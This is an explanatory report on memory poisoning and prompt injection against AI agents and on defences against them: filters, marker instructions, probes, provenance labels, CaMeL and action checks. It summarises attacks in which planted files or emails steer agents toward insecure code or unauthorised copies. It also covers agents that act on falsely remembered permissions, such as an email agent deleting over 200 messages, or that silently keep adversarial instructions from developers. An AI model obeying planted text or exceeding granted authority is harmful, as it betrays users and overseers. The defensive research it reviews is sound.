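A planted instruction could present careless programming as good style rather than call for something as blatant as stealing a key. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested this in October with Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode running Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

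The agents had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The 36 tasks covered 12 kinds of security weakness. For each kind, the researchers wrote two memory files that discouraged the checks that would prevent it, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of an array. One file was worded as measured engineering advice and the other as a firm demand, and neither mentioned security. The researchers counted code as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the original program no longer triggered the fault.

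The memory files had no clear effect on code security. With a file, the share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and it rose in four of the six comparisons. Among 204 pairs of results with and without a file, 30 had only one secure result. The secure result was the one with the file in half of those 30 pairs, as expected by chance.

Such files could still be harmful. Each agent tried each task once per condition, and the researchers say that a difference of fewer than six tasks could be chance, so a small but real effect would have gone unnoticed.

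*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) had a more worrying finding, that insecure preferences stored in the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok can silently influence the code they write in later sessions. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A chat assistant often writes new code with little else to guide it, while a coding agent has a whole project to imitate. The instruction's precision may also matter. In *Bad Memory*, a request for a particular library version usually worked, and such a request leaves the model much less room for interpretation than general advice to trust a function's inputs.

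The agents differed most in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had followed CLAUDE.md by adding no extra checks, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. A developer who read that message would have known that the code was insecure and why.

OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. With DeepSeek, it described the insistent file as an attack there in a third of sessions, and the measured one in none. Across both OpenCode models, it described a file as an attack in 18 sessions but named the file in its final message in only four of them.

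Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code either. On one task, DeepSeek called the file an adversarial instruction and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code. It had written secure code for the same task without the file. The difference could be chance, since the model sometimes writes insecure code even without an attack. Still, a developer can't assume the code is safe, whether or not the agent flags the file.

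### Remembered permissions

Long-running agents also keep records of what they may and may not do, and these records can go wrong without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent whose owner had told it to ask before acting. In February 2026, the agent lost that instruction when its context was condensed into a summary, and it deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

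*Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, an article on a website about Codex, claims that three research groups all concluded that an agent's persistent memory is an "effective authorization policy", meaning that what the memory contains determines what the agent may do. One of the three papers it cites reaches this conclusion, and the other two support parts of it.

#### Permissions that nobody granted

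Cerruti and colleagues make the claim outright. In their main example, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one caterer, then restricts this to lunches. Later, an entry in the company's purchasing system lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. That entry only describes the supplier, but the model that maintains the agent's memory adds refreshments to the permission. When someone requests a $6,000 order of refreshments, the agent places it.

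The researchers tested seven models as memory writers and two as the agents that act on the memory, with tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. A hidden ledger recorded what the managers had really allowed. For a request that the ledger forbids, let F mean that the memory wrongly shows it as permitted, and G that the agent carries it out. The chance that a false permission leads to a forbidden action is

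P(F) × P(G | F)

When structured records were updated session by session, the rate of false permissions reached 45.4% in the worst domain, and the agents acted on 99.0% of those permissions. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the agents carried out only one of 390 forbidden requests.

The test conditions make the 99% less surprising. The agents saw only the memory and the request, with no earlier conversation to consult, and the researchers had chosen models that made no mistakes when the memory was correct. The result shows that a well-behaved agent can't compensate for a false record when it has no other information. The cases were also synthetic, and the researchers had refined them to be challenging.

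When writers saw the whole history at once, an average of 0.8% of forbidden requests were carried out, against 27.7% when they updated the records as they went. In one set of purchasing histories, the researchers varied only how often someone without authority restated a permission that no longer applied. False permissions arose for 0.5% of forbidden requests with no restatements and 17.5% with two. The study had no attacker, but an outsider could put such a restatement in an email.

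The agent's own activity could also mislead the writers. When the researchers added the agent's log to the history, the writers created 171 permission records based only on those log entries, compared with four when the added entries were neutral. In effect, the writers treated the agent's past actions as permission to repeat them. This led to only slightly more forbidden actions. The larger effect was that the agents carried out fewer legitimate requests.

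#### Claims that lose their source

Zhan and colleagues make a narrower claim about the moment a system writes a memory. They call that moment an "implicit authorization boundary" because how the system words the memory affects what later sessions do with it. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and from a source that couldn't speak for the user in the other. For example, a third party mentioning that the user lives in Seattle shouldn't be enough for an agent to change the user's profile.

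Across 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method, the systems stored 26% of the claims that lacked the user's authority, about two thirds of them without the limits that came with their source. This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. The article about Codex attributes the exception to careful records of where each memory came from, but that system stored none of the 350 claims.

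When a memory's source was missing, models couldn't tell whether the user had authorised the requested action. They took it 50.3% of the time when the user had not authorised it and 49.4% when the user had. The 50.3% rate applies when the faulty memory is already in the context. The rate was 16.9% in a test of the whole process with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which included the many claims that the system never stored.

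#### Outside text as the user's history

Xu and colleagues study an attack in which a web page recommends a procedure, the memory writer records it as the user's usual workflow, and the agent treats that record as grounds to act in a later session. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 such attacks in one simulated set led to an action the user had not authorised. The researchers mainly propose a defence, and they argue that memory shouldn't be able to grant this kind of authority. They don't describe memory as the agent's policy.

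The three papers show that a false or misattributed memory can lead an agent to do things that nobody with authority allowed. Such a memory can fairly be called "policy" if the word means what the agent treats as permitted. None of the papers shows a remembered permission overriding a hard limit. If the harness blocks a tool or requires the user to approve each purchase, a sentence in memory doesn't remove either restriction.

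Harnesses also store records, however, including the user's approvals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that these approvals can outlast the task they were given for, so a later action goes ahead without a new request for approval. Limiting an agent's tools also doesn't determine which permitted action it will choose. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, existing permission systems control credentials and tool calls but largely don't cover the stored information that leads an agent to pick one credential or tool over another.

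## Can filters, instructions and training keep planted text out?

To keep planted text from influencing an agent, developers commonly filter incoming text, tell the model which text to distrust, or train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. All three stop many known attacks, but they work much less well against false statements that contain no command and against attackers who adapt their text to the defence.

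### What each defence assumes

A filter is a separate program, usually a classifier or a language model, that reads each email, page or document before the agent does. It can block the item, cut out a passage or warn the user. Filtering works only if planted text looks different from ordinary text, and planted false facts often don't.

Developers can also put markers around outside content and add a system instruction not to obey or save anything inside them. This assumes that the model keeps track of what was inside the markers and follows the developer's rule over a persuasive passage. The role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since the models they tested judged text more by its style than by its tag.

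To train a model to resist injection, developers give it documents containing planted instructions and reward it for doing the user's task instead. Some methods also penalise the response the attacker wanted. Developers are relying on this training to carry over to attacks the model hasn't seen. *LocalAlign* (2026) proposes harder training examples, in which the response the attacker wants is close to the correct one. Memory attacks present the same difficulty, because saving a false preference may differ from saving a real one by only a few words. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents also still has to use the facts in them, so it may accept a false fact planted there.

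### Four filters on MPBench

Dash and colleagues tested four published filters on attacks from MPBench and on harmless texts. PIGuard and CommandSans use small models, DataFilter uses a medium-sized one, and PromptArmor uses a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the filters using examples of memory poisoning.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Command-like caught | Fact-like caught | False alarms |
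|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

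PromptArmor had the best balance, but it still missed more than half of the fact-like attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks.

Retraining had mixed results. CommandSans raised far fewer false alarms. PIGuard caught more than twice as many fact-like attacks, but its false alarms rose sixteenfold. PromptArmor got slightly worse overall. After retraining, all three filters caught between 42% and 47% of fact-like attacks, although PromptArmor's model is about 800 times the size of PIGuard's. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. More examples can teach a filter new suspicious phrases, but a false office policy can have exactly the same wording as a real one, so a filter can't tell them apart from the text alone.

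### What a 1% false-alarm rate costs

Suppose an agent reads 200 harmless emails, pages and documents a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the expected number of false alarms is

200 × 0.01 = 2 a day

or about 730 a year. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, which is about 87%. CommandSans without retraining would flag 90 of the 200 items.

The 1% is uncertain. Every false-alarm rate in the table is a multiple of a third of a percent, which suggests that the researchers used about 300 harmless texts. If so, the 1% represents three false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 3%. This agent could therefore raise between one false alarm every two or three days and six a day.

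Attacks are presumably much rarer than harmless items, so most alarms would be false. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, the agent receives one about every 50 days. A filter with PromptArmor's error rates would raise about 148 false alarms for each attack it caught, and a user who has dismissed that many is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Blocking items silently avoids the warnings but loses two harmless items a day, which might include an invoice. A false alarm does less harm if the agent can still read the item but can't save anything from it.

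In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested two filters on long conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that judged each message separately blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%), the same three in each of three runs. A search for eight kinds of injection phrase blocked none. The model-based filter used 1.5% more tokens, and neither filter measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the study could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. At a rate of 0.4%, the agent with 200 items would average fewer than one false alarm a day. But the rate would probably be higher for an inbox full of payment requests, which look more like attacks than friendly conversation does.

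Dropping even a small share of memories can also affect many questions when an agent needs several memories at once. In another of Bhowmik's tests, a model checked memories as the agent retrieved them and dropped 2.2%. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A reviewer who checked 50 of the dropped memories found good reason to distrust only two. On AgentDojo, false alarms from an injection detector did much more harm. Bhowmik notes that they cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack from 69.0% to 41.5%.

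### Instructions and markers

Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions and markers on their document attacks, using models that save memories themselves. They compared four defences:

- a short set of instructions not to save memories from outside content unless the user confirms them
- a longer set of instructions, optimised by an automated search
- markers around each document, with a reminder after it
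- the short instructions and the markers together

The researchers then reran their attack search with access to the defended prompts to produce an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The table shows write success for behavioural goals. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second is for the adaptive one. "None" means that neither attack got a false memory stored.

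| Model | No defence | Short instructions | Optimised instructions | Markers | Short instructions and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | None | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | None | None | None | 0.0% / 0.2% |
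| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The same short instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.4, so a developer who changes the model has to test the defence again.

The optimised instructions did best against the original attack. A search produced them by testing each draft on attacked documents and on genuine requests to remember something. A language model then read a report of the failures and rewrote the draft. The best draft from the first round handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly, but only 6 of 24 against a stronger attack. A second round raised the score to 24 of 24. The adaptive attack then raised write success on Kimi K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%, but write success stayed at zero on Sonnet and Gemini.

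In some cells the adaptive attack did worse than the original. An attacker could use whichever text works better, so the higher figure matters more, but it isn't an upper limit. In a smaller test, another adaptive version succeeded in up to 61% of cases against Kimi K2.6 with markers, compared with less than 5% in the table. Its write success against GPT-5.5 was 8% at most.

The optimised instructions allow a memory write only when the user's own typed message asks for one. The models still saved almost everything users directly asked them to remember. But the rule stops an agent from noting a flight time in an itinerary unless the user asks, and the researchers didn't measure how much useful information goes unsaved as a result. The instructions also tell the model not to mention the planted text, so the user gets no warning.

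### Scanning documents and reading activations

Pulipaka and colleagues also asked several models with downloadable weights to scan documents and mark where a planted instruction began and ended. A harness could then cut out that passage and keep the rest. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the attacked documents, located the passage in 95.5% to 98.5% of them, and raised no false alarms. A much smaller version, Gemma-4-E2B, located the passage in fewer than half.

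PromptArmor did far worse on MPBench despite using a larger model, probably because the attacks were harder. The scanner was tested on attacks built from 20 fixed templates, some of them well-known tricks such as an order to override earlier instructions. It wasn't tested on the researchers' own optimised attack. The templates also contained instructions that it could detect, whereas many MPBench attacks contain only a false statement.

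Another approach is to examine the model's internal activations as it reads, using small classifiers called probes, like those Ye and colleagues trained. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on 125 documents, with and without planted text. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a random attacked document scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

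Even probes with scores this high can miss many attacks at the low false-alarm rate a useful probe needs. If a probe's outputs for attacked and clean documents followed normal distributions of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would catch about 83%.

Probes also need access to the model's activations, which companies don't share for models such as GPT-5.5, so only the company could add one. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, and they didn't test the probes against an attacker who knew about them. A probe trained on one model was no better than guessing on another until the researchers aligned the two models' activations, which raised its AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85.

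Probes can, however, detect attacks that fail. GPT-OSS-20B never saved a planted memory in 250 attempts, yet the best probe on it scored almost 0.99. Such a probe could help warn users about a hostile document even when their agent resisted it.

### Attackers who adapt

Zhang and colleagues tested their MemGhost attack against an existing input filter, a model trained against injection and a monitor of the agent's actions, and none stopped it reliably. Zang and colleagues placed three existing filters between tool results and memory, including a GPT-5.4 detector designed to look for memory manipulation. Their attack, PipePoison, remained effective even though the attacker knew nothing about the filters.

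An attacker who does know about a defence can do much more. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, covered all three approaches:

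- **Markers:** attacks on a method called Spotlighting rose from as low as 1% with fixed text to over 95%.
- **Training:** attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%.
- **Filters:** attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

These rates don't predict how many hostile emails would succeed. The attackers had large computing budgets, and in the automated tests of filters they saw the filter's score after each attempt. A stranger emailing someone's agent doesn't see those scores, but can practise on their own copy of a public filter or product. Some of the 12 defences were meant for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules, and none of the tests involved persistent memory. The study is strongest as a criticism of testing with fixed attack texts, because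 the same defences looked nearly perfect in those tests and did much worse when attackers adapted to them.

Researchers working on newer defences have largely accepted this criticism. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, and proposes a defence aimed at adaptive ones. *RAISED* (2026), another training method, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack's search never found a first success to build on, and they declined to count this as evidence of robustness.

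Nasr and colleagues argue, based on research on image classifiers, that training makes a model meaningfully robust only if developers keep generating new attacks against it as it learns. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this on a large scale by training an attacking model through self-play and using it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. Gray Swan's attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 27% of the time within 15 attempts. GPT-Red also had less training on multi-turn attacks, which may matter for planted memories because they take effect over several sessions.

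In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues) tested how well training protected a model against prompt injection. The attacker was a group of 16 cooperating AI agents, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Its goal was an unrelated but harmless action, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor, so the model couldn't resist just by recognising harm. Saving a false preference often looks just as harmless, so this test is a better guide to memory attacks than one in which the attacker wants to steal a password.

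Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full budget of attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only 1% over the full budget. Models can therefore become much harder to hijack, but how often they resist also depends on the attacker. When Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attacking agents, Argon resisted in every scenario over the first 150 attempts.

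Google turned off its external defences for these tests, so they measure the models alone. In a separate test with those defences on, an adaptive attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in only six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The defences may have helped, but the attacker was also weaker, had only 25 attempts and was pursuing different goals. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training alone.

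### Is an imperfect filter better than none?

The case for filters is that they take few resources to run and many attackers are careless. Ordinary code can detect the invisible characters in TrapDoor's files, and PromptArmor caught 84% of command-like texts. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tested but still call filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

But an attacker can try more than once. PromptArmor missed about 32% of MPBench's attacks. At that rate, an attacker who sent ten different emails would have a 98% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt were independent. Adding a second filter may not help much. Two filters that each miss 57.5% of fact-like attacks would together miss 33% if their errors were unrelated, but still 57.5% if they missed the same texts. Since both would check for suspicious wording, their errors probably overlap a good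 deal.

False assurance is a more serious objection, because it can cancel out the benefit. If a filter stops two thirds of attacks and the user responds by letting the agent handle three times as much outside text unsupervised, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. The user may be worse off, because nobody is checking the agent's work any more.

Some checks outside the model are much more dependable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's answers let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Checking for secrets is easier than filtering memories, though, because a developer knows which secrets to look for but can't list every false memory in advance.

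A filter is worth running if its false alarms are tolerable and the developer sets the agent's permissions as though the filter weren't there. For example, an agent that needs the user's approval to change a payment address still needs it after the filter has marked an email as safe.

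## Can the memory system limit the damage?

If some planted text will always get past the model and its filters, the memory system has to limit what that text can do. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the June cross-session experiment, argues that developers need to control what may enter an agent's lasting state and when it may influence a later session. The table applies such controls to the invoice email, roughly in the order they act on a memory.

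| Control | Effect on the false invoice preference | Cost to a user who wants the agent to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Store only what the user typed | Stops it | The agent learns no deadlines or addresses from email |
| Ask before saving | Stops it if the user reads the question and says no | Frequent interruptions |
| Record each memory's source | Reveals it, but stops it only if something checks the source before the agent acts | Some useful memories carry less weight |
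| Exclude sessions with outside content | Stops it | The agent learns nothing from any session that involved email or the web |
| Separate memories by task | Stops it only if email and invoicing have different memories | The user has to repeat preferences |
| Delete memories after a set time | Stops it only if the user sends no invoice before then | Real preferences disappear too |
| Check the recipient before sending | Stops the copy, but the false memory remains | Occasional questions about new recipients |

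### Deciding what to store

The simplest rule is to store only what the user typed, but a pasted email thread gets around it because the harness treats the thread as the user's own message. A developer can also ban certain kinds of information from memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude never saves financial account numbers, government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. The rule is for privacy and safety, but it should also keep out a planted bank account number. Email addresses aren't on the list, so the rule wouldn't stop the invoice attack.

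Asking the user to approve a memory works best if the harness shows the request in its own window, with the exact sentence to be saved and its source. Rehberger's attack on Gemini got the user to say "yes" in an ordinary conversation, and the model treated that as permission to save. When the agent runs in the background, the harness has to hold the entry until the user returns. An agent that tries to save ten memories a day makes about 300 requests a month, and a user who has approved hundreds of harmless entries may stop reading them.

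Telling the model to ask the user for confirmation is a weaker defense than having the harness ask. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested two reminders, each placed both before and after the user's request. The first, used while the agent was reading outside content, told it not to save rules from that content without the user's explicit confirmation. The second, used in the later session, told it to get confirmation before any action that might disclose information because of a stored rule. On both agents tested, the first reminder substantially reduced memory writes from images and PDFs, but had a smaller effect on writes from plain text. The second made almost no difference once the rule was in memory.

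Excluding whole sessions from memory needs no judgement from the model or the user. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that does this, and OpenAI's *Memories* confirms it. When `disable_on_external_context` is true, Codex creates no memories from sessions that used web search, tool search or tools connected through MCP, a standard way of linking agents to outside services. The setting is false in OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*, so users have to turn it on. Codex's memory feature is also off by default.

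An email agent with the same rule would not have saved the false preference, but it also would not have saved anything else from that session, including corrections the user typed. A session that reads a poisoned README might still produce memories, because OpenAI's examples of external context don't include files in a code repository.

### Recording where a memory came from

A source label lets the harness treat "the user typed this" differently from "an email claimed this". One obvious use is to rank trusted memories higher in search results:

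score = similarity + λ × trust

Here λ sets how much trust counts. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found no usable value for it, and in the paper's test this kind of ranking protected the agent no better than having no defence. Suppose trust is 1 for the user's own statements and 0 for outside text, and a planted memory has a similarity of 0.80 to the request while a genuine one has 0.70. With λ at 0.05, the planted memory still ranks higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. With λ at 0.40, the genuine one ranks higher, but then no outside memory can outrank it, including the flight time the user is asking about.

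The same study gives a second reason to look beyond filters. Its memory system screened every write in four stages. This screening caught 83.2% of ordinary indirect injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words, but it blocked none of the 360 poisoned memories.

Labels are more useful as a limit on what a memory may authorise. A simple rule is that a memory has no more authority than its least trusted source:

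authority(memory) = min(authority(source 1), …, authority(source n))

If the agent merges the user's statement that invoices go out on Fridays with the email's claim about copies, the merged entry gets the email's low authority. This is safe, but it downgrades a real user preference, so the system should store the two separately.

Xu and colleagues apply this principle in their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. The platform, not the model, records each memory's source, trust level, risk labels and history of rewriting. When the agent calls a tool, the firewall traces each argument back to the memories it came from. In the invoice example, the client's address might come from the accounting system and the extra address from an email. The firewall can then hold back the copy to the extra address without blocking the invoice or banning the agent from reading the email.

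The label on a memory's origin has to survive all later processing. *Ground Truth First* (2026) summarises work by Louck, who proved that defences based on a memory's content or lineage can fail in three ways. The agent's summary may drop the source. A trusted tool may repeat the claim, for example if the agent copies the address into the accounting system and later reads it back as a company record. An attacker may also plant several sources that seem to confirm one another. Louck's system ties authority to the memory's origin in a form that later processing can't alter, and it reduced attack success to 0% with machine-checked guarantees. Those guarantees still depend on the first label being correct. If the user pastes in the attacker's email and the harness records it as the user's words, the system will preserve that error.

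### CaMeL, and data that outlives the task

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates control of a task from the untrusted data the task uses. Without memory, it would handle a request to bill a client like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the client's address, create the invoice, send it".
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and other outside content and extracts the values the program needs.
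3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

An email can't add a step that copies the invoice to a stranger, because the planner wrote the program without reading the email. The email can still contain a false value, such as the wrong address for the client, so the policy has to specify which sources may supply a recipient.

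Persistent memory weakens this separation. The planner needs the user's preferences to write a good program. If it reads them from an ordinary memory store, the planted sentence about copying invoices reaches the one model that was supposed to see no outside text. Common harnesses make this worse because a stored payload enters later sessions through the system prompt, where defences built for tool outputs miss it (*Trojan Hippo Bench*, 2026).

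To keep the separation across sessions, the memory store would have to save CaMeL's labels with each value and restore them on retrieval. The planner should receive only entries that the user wrote or approved. Everything else should go as data to the model that has no tools, and a summary of mixed sources should keep the restrictions of each source. The agent would learn more slowly as a result. If a client emails to ask for invoices in PDF, the agent can remember the request, but it can't make it a standing part of its plan until the user agrees.

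### Separate memories and expiry

Separate memories limit how far a false entry can spread. In Claude, each project has its own memory, so text planted during holiday planning shouldn't affect a work project. But dividing memory by subject may mainly prevent the rarer attacks, since planted text in MemoryDojo seldom affected tasks outside the attacker's chosen domain. Separating reading from acting would help more in the invoice case, because the part of the agent that reads incoming mail doesn't need to write to the memory used for billing.

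An expiry date limits how many chances an attacker gets. If the user sends invoices every week and memories last 30 days, a false preference can affect about four invoices instead of an unlimited number. In the original example, where the next invoice came three weeks later, it would still affect one.

A memory's lifetime also has to be counted from when it was first stored. If each use renews it, a preference applied every week never expires. Planted content can spread to new entries, so a copy should inherit the original's expiry date. Short lifetimes suit facts such as a delivery date much better than preferences, which people expect an agent to keep for years.

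### Blocking recall

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences on nine models with downloadable weights, in 5,040 runs. A fake compliance notice planted in a company's document store told staff to forward all outgoing emails to an "audit" address. In the first session, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. Two unrelated sessions followed, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft project update.

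The conditions favoured the attacker. The store held only three documents, two of them malicious, and the test included only models against which the attack had already succeeded. The results are useful for comparing defences, but not for estimating how often such an attack would work in a real company.

| Defence | Attack success, all nine models | Seven models with reproducible results |
|---|---|---|
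| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Either of two filters on the user's query | 88.9% | 100% |
| Either of two filters on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| No tool for recalling memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The query filters never processed the planted text, because it came from the document store. The document filters did process it but misclassified it as a real policy. The security rules required the agent to check where recalled facts came from and never to email an address the user hadn't given in that session. Only one model followed these rules, and that model's result without a defence didn't reproduce on a restarted machine.

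Removing the recall tool stopped the attack on eight of the nine models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, became less safe. With no defence, it put the attacker's address in a draft but never sent the email. When it couldn't recall the stored rule, it found the original notice in the document store and sent the email in all 40 runs. Leong suggests that the model may have treated a company document as more authoritative than a memory, but didn't test this.

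That reversal also failed to reproduce after a restart, so it is weak evidence about QwQ-32B. But in a separate test on Amazon's hosting service, three other models got around the defence by rebuilding the instruction from the source document. With recall blocked, the attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs with Mistral Large 3, 22 with GPT-OSS-120B and 13 with GLM-5.

Leong didn't measure how blocking recall affects performance on tasks that need memory, but an agent that can't read its memories loses most of the benefit of having them. Blocking recall had side effects even in this test. In all 40 of its runs under attack, Qwen2.5-72B stopped without drafting the update. Two other models invented plausible forwarding rules, which happened to name harmless addresses.

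A gentler version kept the recall tool but filtered its output, removing forwarding instructions and any email address that wasn't in the user's current message. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% on the three models with reproducible results. The filter would stop the invoice attack, but it would also remove the address of an accountant the user does want to copy. An attacker could probably get past it by encoding the address, and it doesn't clean text that the agent fetches from documents.

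### Checking the action itself

Before the agent sends the invoice, a simple check in ordinary code can compare the recipients with the client's record in the accounting system and ask the user about any other address. The check must not rely on the agent's memory or on a record the agent can update from an email. If the user approves the accountant's address, the harness can add it to a list the model can't edit, so the user has to approve it only once.

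This check would work even if every earlier control had failed, but it needs something reliable to compare the action with. No accounting record can show whether a hotel recommendation reflects the user's preferences or an advertiser's influence.

A model can make a more general check. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ShadowMem, which keeps a second memory only for security. Before each action, a small model adds any relevant information to this record, such as that a file is confidential. The same model then uses the record to approve or reject the action. The agent never sees the record, but outside text can still influence what goes into it.

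The researchers trained the model, Qwen3-4B, to do both jobs. They tested it against malicious users who built an attack from tool calls that each looked harmless. Attack success fell from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. ShadowMem used about 7,000 extra tokens per task. The attack rates in this comparison are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so 8.3% probably means two successes in 24 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 27%. When attackers knew the design and targeted both the record and the judge, the rate rose only to 12.5%. Against repeated indirect injections, ShadowMem cut attack success to zero and left the agent's ordinary performance about the same.

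The paper explicitly excludes memory poisoning, and its design wouldn't transfer directly because ShadowMem starts each task with an empty record. In the invoice example, when the user asks for an invoice three weeks after the email, the record contains nothing about where the preference came from, and copying someone on an invoice looks normal. A version for persistent memory would need to keep its record between sessions, which would give attackers a second memory to poison.

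### What current products offer

The main assistants let users see and delete at least some stored memories. The table draws on documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

| Product | Viewing | Limiting | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may be incomplete, and sources below some answers | Turn memory off, or use temporary chats | Separate steps for memories, chats, files and connected apps |
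| Claude | A list of topics in settings | Pause memory, use incognito chats, or work in a project with its own memory | Delete one topic, or reset everything permanently |
| Gemini | A list of saved information | Control whether Gemini uses past chats | Delete individual saved entries |
| Codex | Local memory files | Leave memory off, set it for each thread, or exclude sessions with outside content | Delete or edit files for memories made from the screen |

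Google's October 2026 privacy page lists a setting for a memory summary. Microsoft's report on recommendation poisoning advises Copilot users to delete any memory they don't recognise.

Some of these controls do less than their names suggest. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalised option at the start, so a planted preference can affect a chat the user thinks of as separate. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but does not delete its source.

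Companies are also extending the reach of memories for convenience. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced in August 2026 that Claude's chat and its task agent, Cowork, now share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. Claude also saves topics during the conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. A false preference saved during a chat can therefore be available to Cowork as soon as the user gives it a task. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the documentation for a feature that builds Codex memories from the user's screen, warns of a higher risk of prompt injection.

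Apart from Codex's exclusion setting, these controls mostly depend on the user already suspecting something. The user has to open a settings page, read through entries that are nearly all genuine, and notice the false one. A notice when a memory is saved would help more. Claude shows one when it saves something on a sensitive topic such as health, if the user has allowed it to save such topics, but Anthropic's list of them doesn't cover a preference about invoices.

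### Recovering after an attack

Someone who finds a false memory should pause the memory feature and copy the entry before deleting it, because its wording and date may be the only clues to its source. In Claude, pausing keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them or adding more. A reset cannot be undone.

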